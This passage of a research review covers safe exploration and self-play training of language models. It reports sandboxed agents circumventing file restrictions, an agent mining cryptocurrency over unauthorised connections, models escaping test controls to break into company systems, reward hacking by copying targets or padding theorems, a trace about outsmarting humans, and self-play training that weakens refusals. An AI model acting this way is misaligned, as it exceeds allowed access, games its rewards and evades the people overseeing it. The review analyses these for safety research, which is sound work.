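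People also have to be able to recognise the danger. They could see the edge of the arena, but they may not recognise a harmful drug combination or a subtle way of tampering with a reward. ReQueST can teach an agent what people know about danger without an accident, but it cannot find a hazard that neither the labellers nor the data reveal. Real trials sometimes uncover such hazards.

The environment model also has to be accurate enough to trust. In principle, designers could watch the finished agent act inside the model and approve it before it does anything real. Rahtz and colleagues' model was not good enough for this. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. The researchers ended up choosing the reward model's settings by testing the resulting agents in the arena itself, which they note would not be possible in a real-world task. Planning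 was also slow, taking about 15 minutes on 50 machines for 15 seconds of play.

### Agents that explore with real tools

Language-model agents learn by running commands, editing files and using websites. The closest counterpart to ReQueST for these agents is ToolEmu, in which a language model makes up the tools' responses, so a risky action has no real consequences. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied such risks when testing agents, not when training them.

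Large-scale training instead lets agents take real actions inside sandboxes, isolated computers meant to contain any damage. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system used by the Chinese company DeepSeek. A single unit of it runs about 3 million sandboxes a day. A sandbox has to be close enough to an ordinary machine to run unmodified software, because the agent's reward depends on real results, such as whether a program passes its tests. If an imitation made up those results, the agent would learn to satisfy the imitation, and what it learned might not work on a real machine.

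Sandboxes limit the damage from exploration but do not prevent it. Huang and colleagues report that agents searched for leftover answers in files outside their tasks. After the company restricted access to those files, one agent's attempt to get around the restriction corrupted a file system and forced it to shut down. Ordinary commands also caused accidents, such as when one agent's text search of its whole machine triggered a bug and crashed the operating system. The company now limits which files and network services each agent can reach, but Huang and colleagues say this addresses only part of the problem and offers no general defence against destructive behaviour.

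*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how the team's language-model agent, ROME, acted outside its sandbox during reinforcement learning. The agent made unauthorised network connections and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in a task or needed to complete one.

The team learned of this from Alibaba Cloud's firewall alerts, not from its own training measurements. It first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team then compared the times of the alerts with the training records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the incident with a long-standing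 prediction that capable AI systems will seek certain resources whatever their final goals.

The incident is weak evidence for that prediction. The report calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of using tools under reinforcement learning, but it does not show that mining helped the agent earn reward or that the agent planned to use the proceeds. An agent that tries many sequences of commands may run a harmful one without any such purpose. The records do show that the agent's own actions caused the traffic, and that a security system built for other purposes detected what the training team had missed.

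In response, the team collected examples of unsafe situations and planted similar hazards in ordinary tasks, such as a coding job in which changing a protected system file looks like a convenient shortcut. It then produced safe solutions to these tasks for later training. Like ReQueST's lowest-reward rule, this approach deliberately adds rare dangers to the training data. However, people had to think of each kind of danger first, and nobody had anticipated the mining.

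### When training rewards a dangerous discovery

A harmful act during exploration does more lasting damage if the agent gets a reward for it, because training then makes the act more likely. ReQueST avoids this by having a person judge the behaviour before the agent can carry it out. In most training with tools, a program scores the outcome afterwards, so a forbidden shortcut that produces the same outcome as honest work can earn the same reward.

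OpenAI found signs of this after an incident in July 2026, when its models escaped the controls on an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that were off limits. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents learned to do such things when their intended tools were missing or broken. OpenAI says that rewarding this behaviour may have contributed to the incident.

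Tasks that no model could solve also contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never before solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. An agent with an impossible task and no reward for giving up has a reason to keep trying stranger methods. OpenAI is therefore adding graders that reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and began moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes.

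Reducing exploration would not necessarily make agents safer. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in text versions of small grid puzzles, each with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters quickly settled on a strategy that earned the visible reward, before they had ever tried the safe one. Prompts to explore and training settings that encourage variety did not fix this. The visible reward left out the safety measure, so more exploration could have helped only if the safe strategy also earned a high visible reward.

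### Checking an action before it happens

Like ReQueST, some recent methods judge an action before the agent takes it. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) train agents to plan, check whether the plan is safe, and then act or refuse. A language model compares pairs of complete attempts and rewards the better one, so the training covers intermediate steps as well as the final answer. The benefits varied between models. Unlike ReQueST, this method leaves the safety check to the agent and compares attempts only after they have run.

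*CASEL* (2026) places a separate check between the agent and its tools, and bases the scrutiny each action gets on its likely consequences. A search and a bank transfer may each have a 20 percent chance of being wrong, but a failed search wastes a few seconds, while a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse. If the mistaken transfer would lose $1,000, the expected loss is $200, compared with almost nothing for the search. A rule based on uncertainty alone treats the two actions the same. A rule that picks queries only for their information does too, unless people have first made sure that asking is harmless.

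This kind of check works only if someone can estimate the consequences in advance. The search that crashed a machine at DeepSeek would probably have passed, since reading files is normally one of the safest things an agent can do. Testing the search on an imitated tool probably wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because a language model simulating the computer would have returned plausible search results instead of a crash.

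## Absolute Zero: a language model that sets its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model without any human-written problems or answers. The same model acts as both proposer and solver, writing short programming puzzles and then attempting them. Python checks its answers, so the model chooses what it practises on but cannot decide which answers are correct.

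### How a round of training works

Every exercise has three parts: a program, an input, and the output the program returns for that input. The solver has to work out the missing part. Suppose a program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so that the list 1, 2, 3 gives 12. It can serve in three kinds of exercise:

- To predict the output, the solver sees the program and the list and should answer 12.
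- To find an input, the solver sees the program and the number 12. Any list that adds up to 6 is correct, because Python runs the program on the solver's list and compares only the outputs.
- To infer the program, the solver sees several inputs with their outputs, plus a short hint, and writes a program that fits them. Python also tests it on pairs the solver has not seen, so a program that merely lists the visible answers fails.

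For the first two kinds of exercise, the proposer writes the program and the input, and Python computes the output, so the proposer doesn't need to solve its own exercises and can't supply wrong answers. For the third kind, the proposer takes a program from an earlier exercise and writes new inputs and the hint.

Training starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged. Each round then has five steps:

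1. The proposer sees up to six earlier exercises and writes one that differs from them.
2. Python runs the new program. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden modules or give different outputs on two runs.
3. The solver attempts the accepted exercises. Eight attempts at an exercise give an estimate of its solve rate, the share of attempts that succeed.
4. Python marks the answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses half a point and a badly formatted one loses a full point. The proposer also loses a point for an invalid exercise.
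5. A single update trains the model in both roles. It compares each reward with the average for the same role and the same kind of exercise, so the solver does not lose out because one kind is harder than another.

The checks in the second step are a gate, a filter outside the learner's control that determines which self-written exercises enter training. They also provide some protection, since the computer has to run whatever the proposer writes. For instance, the published list of forbidden modules includes tools for starting other programs. But the list can block only the modules its writers thought of, and Zhao and colleagues recommend a separate code-running service for greater safety.

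### The proposer's reward

The proposer earns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Otherwise,

reward = 1 − solve rate

If the solver attempts an exercise eight times, the reward is 0 when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Two successes give a solve rate of 0.25 and a reward of 0.75. The highest possible reward, 0.875, goes to an exercise the solver gets right only once, although Zhao and colleagues describe the rule as favouring moderate difficulty.

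The proposer cannot count on exactly one success, however. If each attempt has a one in eight chance of succeeding, all eight fail about a third of the time and the exercise earns nothing. For an exercise that the solver gets right with probability *p*, the average reward is

(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)^8

This is highest, at about 0.65, when *p* is about 0.26, and falls to 0.53 when *p* is one eighth and 0.50 when *p* is one half. So, on average, the proposer does best by writing exercises that the solver gets right about one time in four.

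The proposer's reward does not depend on why the solver fails the other three times. An exercise based on a coin toss would be rejected because its output changes between runs. But a program that scrambled a number through hundreds of steps and returned only the remainder after dividing by four would give the same output every time. A solver that could not follow the steps would guess correctly about a quarter of the time, so the proposer would earn close to the maximum average reward even though the solver's correct answers were mostly luck.

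Although one model plays both roles, the scoring does not encourage it to fail on purpose as solver to earn more as proposer. Each response gets only the reward for its own role, so a deliberately wrong answer loses half a point and gets no credit for making the exercise look hard.

### Gains in coding and mathematics

Zhao and colleagues trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Most came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, including "coder" versions already trained on a lot of code. The table shows average scores on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks, before and after training.

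| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen coder, 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |

Although every exercise involved code, the Qwen models improved more in mathematics than in coding. Some of this gain may come from bringing out skills they already had. The 14-billion-parameter model started with a lower mathematics score than the 7-billion-parameter one but finished well ahead. Its low starting score probably reflects its way of answering more than a lack of knowledge.

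The 7-billion-parameter coder model reached an overall score of 50.4. Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best comparison model trained on human-curated problems, used 57,000 of them and scored 48.6. In coding, the self-taught model scored 61.6 and the best comparison model scored 61.3, a gap that one or two more correct answers on the smallest coding benchmark could close. In mathematics, the self-taught model scored 39.1 and the best comparison model scored 45.8. Most of the comparison models had trained on only one of the two subjects, so the overall score, which averages the two, favoured a model fairly good at both.

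The starting models also differed, since Open-Reasoner-Zero began from the general version of Qwen, not the coder version. When trained on self-set exercises, the general version scored 46.8, 1.8 points below Open-Reasoner-Zero. On Llama, training on human-written mathematics problems raised the overall score by 4.5 points, compared with 3.2 for self-set exercises. A model can therefore get much of the benefit of thousands of human-written problems without using any, but these results do not show that its own exercises are better.

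Rewarding the proposer contributed little. The general 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.8 before training and 46.8 after the full method. When Zhao and colleagues prompted it to write exercises but trained it only as a solver, it reached 45.4, four-fifths of the full gain. Removing the earlier exercises from the proposer's prompt lowered the final score more, to 43.8, possibly because the new exercises became less varied.

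### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of its training, the Llama model's reasoning for a new exercise included a plan for a "ludicrous and convoluted" function. The stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment". They reported several worrying passages from this model and concluded that such training still needs human oversight.

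The passage comes close to describing the model's assigned task. The proposer is told to create a puzzle, described as an IQ test, that demands deep reasoning from a "test subject". It also receives a higher reward when the solver fails more often, provided the solver succeeds at least once. A model trained on a lot of fiction about clever machines could describe this task in such language without having any wider aim.

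One trace shows that a model can produce such text under these conditions, but not how often this happens, whether training made it more common, or whether the stated aim affects anything else the model does. To find out, researchers could give the same instructions to the model before and after training, and to a copy trained on human-written problems, and count similar passages in thousands of traces from each. This model's written reasoning is also a poor guide to what it is doing. In another trace, the model gave a variable the value "codecandide", which appears nowhere in the program, and still reached the right answer.

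### R-Zero and majority-vote labels

In most subjects, no program can work out the right answer to a new question. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the executor with a vote. It trains two copies of one model in turn, one to propose mathematics questions and the other to solve them. The solver answers each question ten times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct.

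The proposer earns the most when half of the ten answers match the most common one:

reward = 1 − 2 × |share that match − 0.5|

The proposer earns 1 for a question that gets five matching answers, 0.6 for three or seven, and 0 for ten. A penalty reduces this reward if the question resembles others in the same batch. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and a filter keeps those on which three to seven answers match. The solver trains on these, earning 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other.

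This share measures agreement, not the true solve rate. If six of the ten answers contain the same mistake, the solver is rewarded for repeating it and not for giving the correct answer.

To check how often this happened, Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The majority answer was right for 79 percent of the questions in the first round, 69 percent in the second and 63 percent in the third, a drop too large to be chance. The questions also got harder. The solver from the first round answered 59 percent of that round's questions correctly but only 47 percent of the third round's. GPT-4o may have made more mistakes on the harder questions, so the true figures are uncertain.

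A solver can still learn from labels that are wrong more than a third of the time if they are right more often than its own single attempts. Even after training on the third round's questions, the solver was right on them only 50.5 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the majority labels. Majority voting loses this advantage when the solver's most common answer is wrong.

R-Zero's benchmark gains were nevertheless similar to Absolute Zero's. R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 42.6 to 49.9, and that of an 8-billion model from 48.6 to 53.7. Huang and colleagues report scores of 46.4 and 52.7 for Absolute Zero on the same models. That comparison favours R-Zero because it had practised on mathematics questions, while Absolute Zero had practised on code. On general reasoning, the two methods scored almost the same with the 8-billion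 model, and Absolute Zero did better with a 3-billion model from another family.

Training the proposer mattered more in R-Zero than in Absolute Zero, at least for the smaller model. With an untrained proposer, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 45.0 and the 8-billion one 52.1, so training the proposer accounted for about two-thirds of the smaller model's gain and about one-third of the larger one's. Training on human-labelled problems still gave slightly better results than R-Zero, with the 4-billion model averaging 45.0 rather than 44.3 across ten benchmarks. A fourth round of self-set questions then lowered that model's mathematics score by about 2.5 points.

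### Beyond code and mathematics

By 2026, researchers had extended the proposer-solver method to several other kinds of task. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies it to models that handle images as well as text. With no outside training data, an 8-billion-parameter model improved its average score on visual mathematics from 50.7 to 54.1 percent in three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising after two more. The model improved less on general visual understanding.

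Researchers have also used the method to train agents that call tools such as a code interpreter. In one design, the proposer gets extra reward when the solver uses a tool. This encourages the proposer to write exercises that need tools, but it may also encourage exercises that prompt the solver to call a tool it doesn't need.

*G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, where marking is harder. A vote works in mathematics because correct solutions usually end in the same number, but good essays on one subject would all be different, so there is no most common answer to reward. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the proposer and solver. A judge can compare essays, but one that comes from the same model as the writer may share its blind spots, and the learner would then influence the marking as well as the exercises. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025)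 brings people back at an earlier stage by showing the proposer some human-written tasks as examples.

### Does self-set training weaken refusals?

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether practising on these puzzles, which ask for nothing harmful, affects how often a model refuses dangerous requests. The study used four models that Zhao and colleagues had released, and gave each the same harmful requests before and after its self-set training. The first three columns of results show the percentage of responses that a judge model rated safe, and the last shows the percentage of requests for malicious code that the model refused.

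| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Malicious code refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All twelve safety scores fell, by about 3 to 12 points. Refusals fell much more. The smaller coder model refused 50 of 160 requests for malicious code before training and 1 afterwards. Shao and colleagues also repeated the training of two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually.

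The smaller declines could occur without any change in the models' willingness to help with harmful requests. The general models had not yet learned to act as polite assistants, and a judge may rate a muddled reply to a harmful request as safe, so training a model to answer clearly could lower its safety score. This explanation works less well for the malicious-code test, which counts refusals.

It is also unclear whether the model's choice of exercises caused the decline. Shao and colleagues compared each model only with its own starting point, so extended training on human-written coding puzzles might have had the same effect. They suggest that safety training is often shallow and easily eroded by later training, which would apply to puzzles from any source. In another of their experiments, refusals declined without self-set exercises or further training. They had a 480-billion-parameter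 coding model work through an existing set of programming tasks and summarise the strategies it used. When they added these summaries to its prompt, its refusal rate on the malicious-code test fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent.

SEAgent, a computer-use agent that plans its own curriculum, also became less safe. It generates progressively harder tasks from its recent failures. After this training, it completed 55.3 percent of the unsafe actions in a test of risky computer tasks, up from 39.5 percent. The rate fell in one of the test's ten categories, but on phishing websites it rose from 18.2 to 71.4 percent. The trained agent also followed an instruction it had previously refused, which was to insert a horrifying picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers.

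These results fit the 2026 experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, in which a model became more willing to follow harmful requests after training on comments from friendly users. In both cases, the model's refusals weakened even though the training material was harmless. Absolute Zero's rewards depend only on valid exercises and correct answers, so nothing in its training would correct such a decline.

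Shao and colleagues tried to reverse the decline with a short round of safety training. On the general 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the HarmBench score from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below the original 64. Out of 400 requests, the model gave 18 fewer safe responses after self-set training, then 13 more after the safety training. They also recommend testing each update for safety before deployment and keeping earlier versions to return to. The decline was gradual, so the difference between one version and the next may be too small to notice, and those tests would need to compare each new version with the original model.

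## Why self-set exercises degrade over long training

Suppose a proposer writes two exercises that the solver gets right half the time. One is a calculation the solver has partly mastered, and the other is to guess whether a coin landed heads or tails. After more training, the solver gets the calculation right 95 percent of the time but still guesses the coin correctly only half the time. Under Absolute Zero's reward rule, with eight attempts at each exercise, the proposer receives an average of 0.05 for the calculation and 0.50 for the coin. A rule that peaks at a solve rate of one half would give it 0.10 for the calculation and 0.73 for the coin. The proposer's reward for the calculation shrinks as the solver learns, but its reward for the coin exercise stays the same, even though the solver can learn nothing from it.

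Any other formula based only on the solve rate has the same flaw, because a coin flip and a half-learned calculation have the same solve rate. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that the common formula *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the solve rate, does not measure whether an exercise is new or differs from the others. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), replacing Absolute Zero's rule with one that peaks at a solve rate of one half lowered final accuracy by 2 percent.

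An alternative is to reward changes in the solve rate. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to obtain any of 107 items in Minecraft. The agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle, so if 20 percent of games start there, its success rate cannot exceed 20 percent, however well it has learned the task. Their curriculum therefore favoured tasks whose success rate had recently risen or fallen. With this curriculum and a bonus for exploring, the agent learned to obtain 82 items at least occasionally, compared with 17 for an agent that practised all tasks equally without the bonus.

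Progress is harder to measure on self-written exercises, since the solver may see each one only once. Eight attempts per exercise are also too few. If the exercise is to guess a coin flip, the solve rate over eight attempts typically misses the true rate by about 0.18, so two measurements can easily differ by 0.25 through luck alone. A proposer rewarded for apparent progress could still earn reward by setting coin-flip exercises.

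Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, try to measure directly how much a set of exercises can teach a model by adding up how much better it predicts the data after training than when it first saw them. A fair coin flip carries one bit of surprise at first and, unless the model memorises the result, one bit after training, so it adds nothing to the total. An outcome set by a simple rule might carry one bit at first and almost none later. The total depends on the model, since a larger model may be able to learn a pattern that looks random to a smaller one.

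When Liu and colleagues applied this measure to training modelled on Absolute Zero, it fluctuated sharply between rounds instead of rising steadily. They acknowledge that the measure is new and that a model may learn structure that doesn't help with the tasks people care about.

Unlearnable exercises can also damage a solver. In one experiment in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025), the solver received a reward of 0 or 1 at random, whatever it answered. Its average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell to nearly zero.

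### Testing the gate and the rewards separately

A program that prints heads or tails at random passes Absolute Zero's two-run check half the time, because the check only requires the two outputs to match. If the check used ten runs, only one such program in 512 would pass. Absolute Zero also deducts a point for an invalid exercise, so the proposer would lose an average of 0.25 points for each of these programs it submitted. If invalid exercises scored zero, as they do in *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer would gain about 0.25 points instead.

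Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested how much the gate matters compared with the rewards. One Qwen3 model with four billion parameters wrote short Python programs and predicted what they would print. The experiment varied three parts of the system:

- The proposer earned one minus the solver's accuracy over eight attempts. Accuracy meant matching either the program's true output or the output the proposer had claimed.
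- The solver gave 16 answers to each problem. Each answer earned a reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with the other answers. If 12 of the 16 answers were "7", each of those earned 0.75, whether or not 7 was correct.
- The gate either applied the two-run check or admitted every exercise in a readable format.

They repeated the experiment on a twin task in a small invented language with 15 operations. Every program in it returns a single whole number, so no exercise has an ambiguous answer. Because the language was invented, the model could not have learned it beforehand. The table shows final accuracy in percent. Before training, the model scored about 14 percent on Python and 53 percent on the twin task.

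| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Python | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 71 | 61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 67 | 63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 67 | 60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.2 | 50 |
| Claimed output | True output | Off | 0.6 | 58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.2 | 38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.7 | 18 |

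On Python, the gate mattered far more than the rewards. With the gate on, a solver with no access to true answers did almost as well as one scored on them. Without the gate, every version collapsed, and the models also got worse at two related tasks: working out a program's input and writing code.

The twin results are less clear-cut. Each score comes from 150 test problems, so chance alone would typically shift it by about 4 points. The improvements of 7 to 10 points with the gate on are not much larger than that, but the falls to 38 and 18 percent are far too large to be due to chance.

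### Two routes to collapse

A solver rewarded for agreement can earn the maximum by giving the same answer every time. Without the gate, the Python solvers trained this way reached that state within about 200 steps, with nearly all their answers agreeing and almost none correct. Training could not then fix the problem, because it compares the rewards of different answers and all 16 answers now earned the same reward. These solvers also got worse on the twin task, so quirks of Python cannot be the whole cause.

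Solvers scored on true outputs collapsed for another reason. Without the gate, the training pool filled with programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the machine. For example, a program that prints an unordered set of words may list them differently each time. A solver can predict the right words and still be marked wrong because Python printed them in a different order. The reward for such exercises is effectively random, even though it comes from a real execution.

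The twin language rules out this kind of ambiguity, which is the gate's most important function. This explains why solvers scored on true outputs largely maintained their performance there without a gate. They ended at 50 and 58 percent, close to where they started, and neither clearly improved.

Giving the proposer access to true outputs did not prevent collapse in a solver rewarded for agreement, and on Python without a gate, it sped up the collapse. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They suggest that a proposer scored against true outputs writes cleaner programs, and that the solver's answers come to agree more easily on those programs.

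This explanation is uncertain. Pu and colleagues also write that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous exercises, which seems to count against it, and they did not vary the clarity of the programs separately. On the twin task, the solver paired with the better-informed proposer finished at 38 percent and the other solver at 18 percent. The experiment does show that checking the proposer's work against the truth cannot make up for rewarding the solver for wrong answers.

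### How much can the gate leak?

Pu and colleagues next let a fixed share of failing programs through the gate, using the version in which neither role's reward depended on true outputs. When no failing programs got through, the solver's agreement reward exceeded its true accuracy on the training exercises by 0.16. When 5 percent of them got through, this gap rose to 0.44, but accuracy on separate Python test problems fell only slightly, from 67.4 to 66.8 percent.

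Test accuracy was still 65.1 percent with a 20 percent leak but fell to 0.4 percent with a 40 percent leak. At that level of leak, a broader average over several kinds of test was 32.9 percent, slightly above where it started, and it dropped below its starting level only when the leak reached 70 percent. A team watching only the broader average could have missed the failure of the skill it was training.

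The gap in training accuracy was a much earlier warning sign, but measuring it requires true answers to the training exercises. If a system relies on agreement because it has no such answers, only the rising reward would be visible.

The share of invalid programs in the pool can also be much higher than the leak rate. If half of the proposer's programs are invalid and the check wrongly admits 5 percent of those, about 5 percent of the admitted programs are invalid. If nine in ten are invalid, the same leak rate makes 31 percent of the admitted programs invalid. So even if the check's error rate stays fixed, the solver trains on a larger share of invalid programs as the proposer gets worse.

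In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5 percent. The model's accuracy stayed close to that of the strictly gated model until step 400, but by step 450 it was 42 percent, compared with 67 percent for the strictly gated model. Starting from a well-trained model therefore did not make a small leak safe. However, the run that had leaked 5 percent from the beginning showed no such drop, so the size of the effect may vary a lot between runs.

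Even with a perfect gate, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from stored exercises until about step 440, when it stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's exercises were usable. Relaxing the gate did not help, mainly because too few exercises were of suitable difficulty.

### Self-marking on human-written problems

A solver rewarded for agreeing with itself can collapse even if it has no influence over its exercises. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on existing mathematics problems with the answers hidden. The model produced 32 solutions to each problem and, as in R-Zero, earned a reward for matching its own most common answer.

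This worked well at first. On two of three collections of problems, the model's best scores matched those from training with the correct answers. On the third, a harder collection called DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply just as the model's reward jumped. By then, the model was writing essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

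*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) found the same rise and fall with every reward it tested that came only from the model's own answers or confidence. The paper attributes this to sharpening, in which training strengthens whatever the model already favours. If a model gives the correct answer to a question 60 percent of the time, rewarding its most common answer pushes that share towards 100 percent. If it instead gives the correct answer 40 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 percent, the same training pushes the correct answer's share towards zero.

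These results cast doubt on Pu and colleagues' claim that a strict gate is enough to keep training stable under any reward. DAPO's problems have definite answers, yet training on agreement still failed. Pu and colleagues may have stopped too early to see such a failure. Their solver practised on eight problems per step for at most 700 steps, or 5,600 problems counting repeats. The model that collapsed on DAPO had practised on at least 6,400 problems by the time its accuracy peaked.

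The gate may also have helped by limiting the number of new problems. He et al. and Shafayat et al. both found agreement training more stable on small problem sets. On a set of 30 competition problems, for instance, the model settled on an answer to each, which left little for training to change.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies for the collapse. The first was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, and 1 percent of DAPO was enough for this set. The second was to train on fixed majority answers from the original model. Training then remained stable and did about as well, because the solver could no longer change the answers it had to match. The last was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse considerably.

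### Valid exercises that teach little

An exercise can have a definite, correct answer and still be worthless. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They wanted to solve as many of 3,323 target problems as possible. For each unsolved target, a proposer wrote a related but easier theorem for the solver to practise on. The proposer initially received a higher reward for theorems the solver proved less often, as long as the solver proved them at least once and they were not among the easiest 30 percent of the batch.

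In long runs, the proposer began writing needlessly complicated theorems. The share with conclusions that joined several claims with "or" rose above 80 percent, compared with less than 10 percent of the targets. Conclusions also became nearly ten times as long. A proof of "A or B or C" needs to establish only one of the three, but the solver first has to find one it can prove. That search probably made the theorems hard enough to earn a reward without requiring any technique that would help with the targets.

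The solver had more provable exercises than before but progressed more slowly on the targets. The slowdown became clear only after about four million generated answers, so a shorter experiment would not have shown it.

To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues added a judge, which they call the Guide. It was a copy of the original model that did not change during the run. It rated each theorem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether it had unnecessary assumptions, 0 for no and 1 for yes. The score was

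relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − unnecessary assumptions)

with a minimum of zero. A complexity rating of 3 or 4 also reduced the whole score to zero. For example, a relevant theorem rated 4 for relevance and 1 for complexity, with no unnecessary assumptions, scored 6. If the proposer attached several unrelated "or" clauses, the complexity rating would rise to at least 3 and the theorem would score nothing. The proposer's reward was this score multiplied by the reward for difficulty, so it could not make up for a worthless theorem by making it harder.

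With the judge, the theorems stayed about as long and as simple as the targets, and the system solved more targets at every stage of training than without it. From fitted curves, Bailey and colleagues estimate that the system would eventually solve 67.1 percent of the targets with the judge and 65.5 percent without it. That difference is only slightly larger than the uncertainty of the fit, which they put at about 1.1 points.

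Showing the proposer an unsolved target seems to have mattered more than the judge. With the targets but no judge, the system still clearly outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. When Bailey and colleagues removed both, the advantage disappeared. The proposer still found many theorems that were hard for the solver, but practising on them did not help the solver solve any more targets. People supplied the targets, so the proposer chose only how to work towards them.

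The complete system's predicted final solve rate was about 7 percent higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. After 6.3 million generated answers, its 7-billion-parameter solver had solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. That comparison favours the smaller model, which had practised on these problems for many rounds.

People also contributed more to the judge than its name suggests. Bailey and colleagues first ran a long test, identified flaws in the theorems it produced, and revised the judge's instructions to penalise those flaws. The final instructions specifically describe conclusions with too many "or" clauses. The results show that a model can apply a standard that people wrote after seeing a failure. They are much weaker evidence that the model would have noticed that failure on its own, or that it would notice a new kind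 of failure.

The judge also could not help when the solver became too predictable. Under one common training method, the solver gave nearly the same proof on every attempt, so it solved each theorem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward for either kind of theorem, so it stopped learning. Bailey and colleagues avoided this with a simpler method that trained the solver only on successful proofs of theorems it solved at most half the time.

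### Copying the reference problem

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the reward for difficulty with an estimate of how much an exercise would help with chosen reference problems. It calculates one gradient for the exercise and one for the reference problems, each describing how training on a solution would change the model's parameters. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when their directions are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. An exercise that asks for the result of a coin flip should earn little on average, because learning to guess the result has no consistent connection with solving the reference problems.

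In the coding experiment, the reference was a set of 32 human-written mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. Across three runs, the new reward beat Absolute Zero's by an average of 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics, but the mathematics scores varied so much between runs that the mathematics gain could be chance. Calculating gradients made training slower, and when both methods had used 69 hours of GPU time, the gains were only 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

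The theorem-proving experiment had no such hidden set. Each new theorem started from one the solver had already proved, whose proof served as the reference. The proposer therefore had access to the problem it had to match, and copying it was the easiest way to do so. By the 75th round, 96 percent of the theorems eligible for reward were close copies of their starting theorem. In an earlier check, 78 percent were the same theorem with only the names changed.

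The remedy was to multiply the reward by one minus the overlap in wording. A copy with a cosine of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 earns 0.095, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.4 earns 0.30. Close copies fell below 0.5 percent. The system matched the difficulty reward's final result with 40 percent less GPU time, but after 150 rounds the totals were nearly the same, at 2,031 and 2,010 solved targets.

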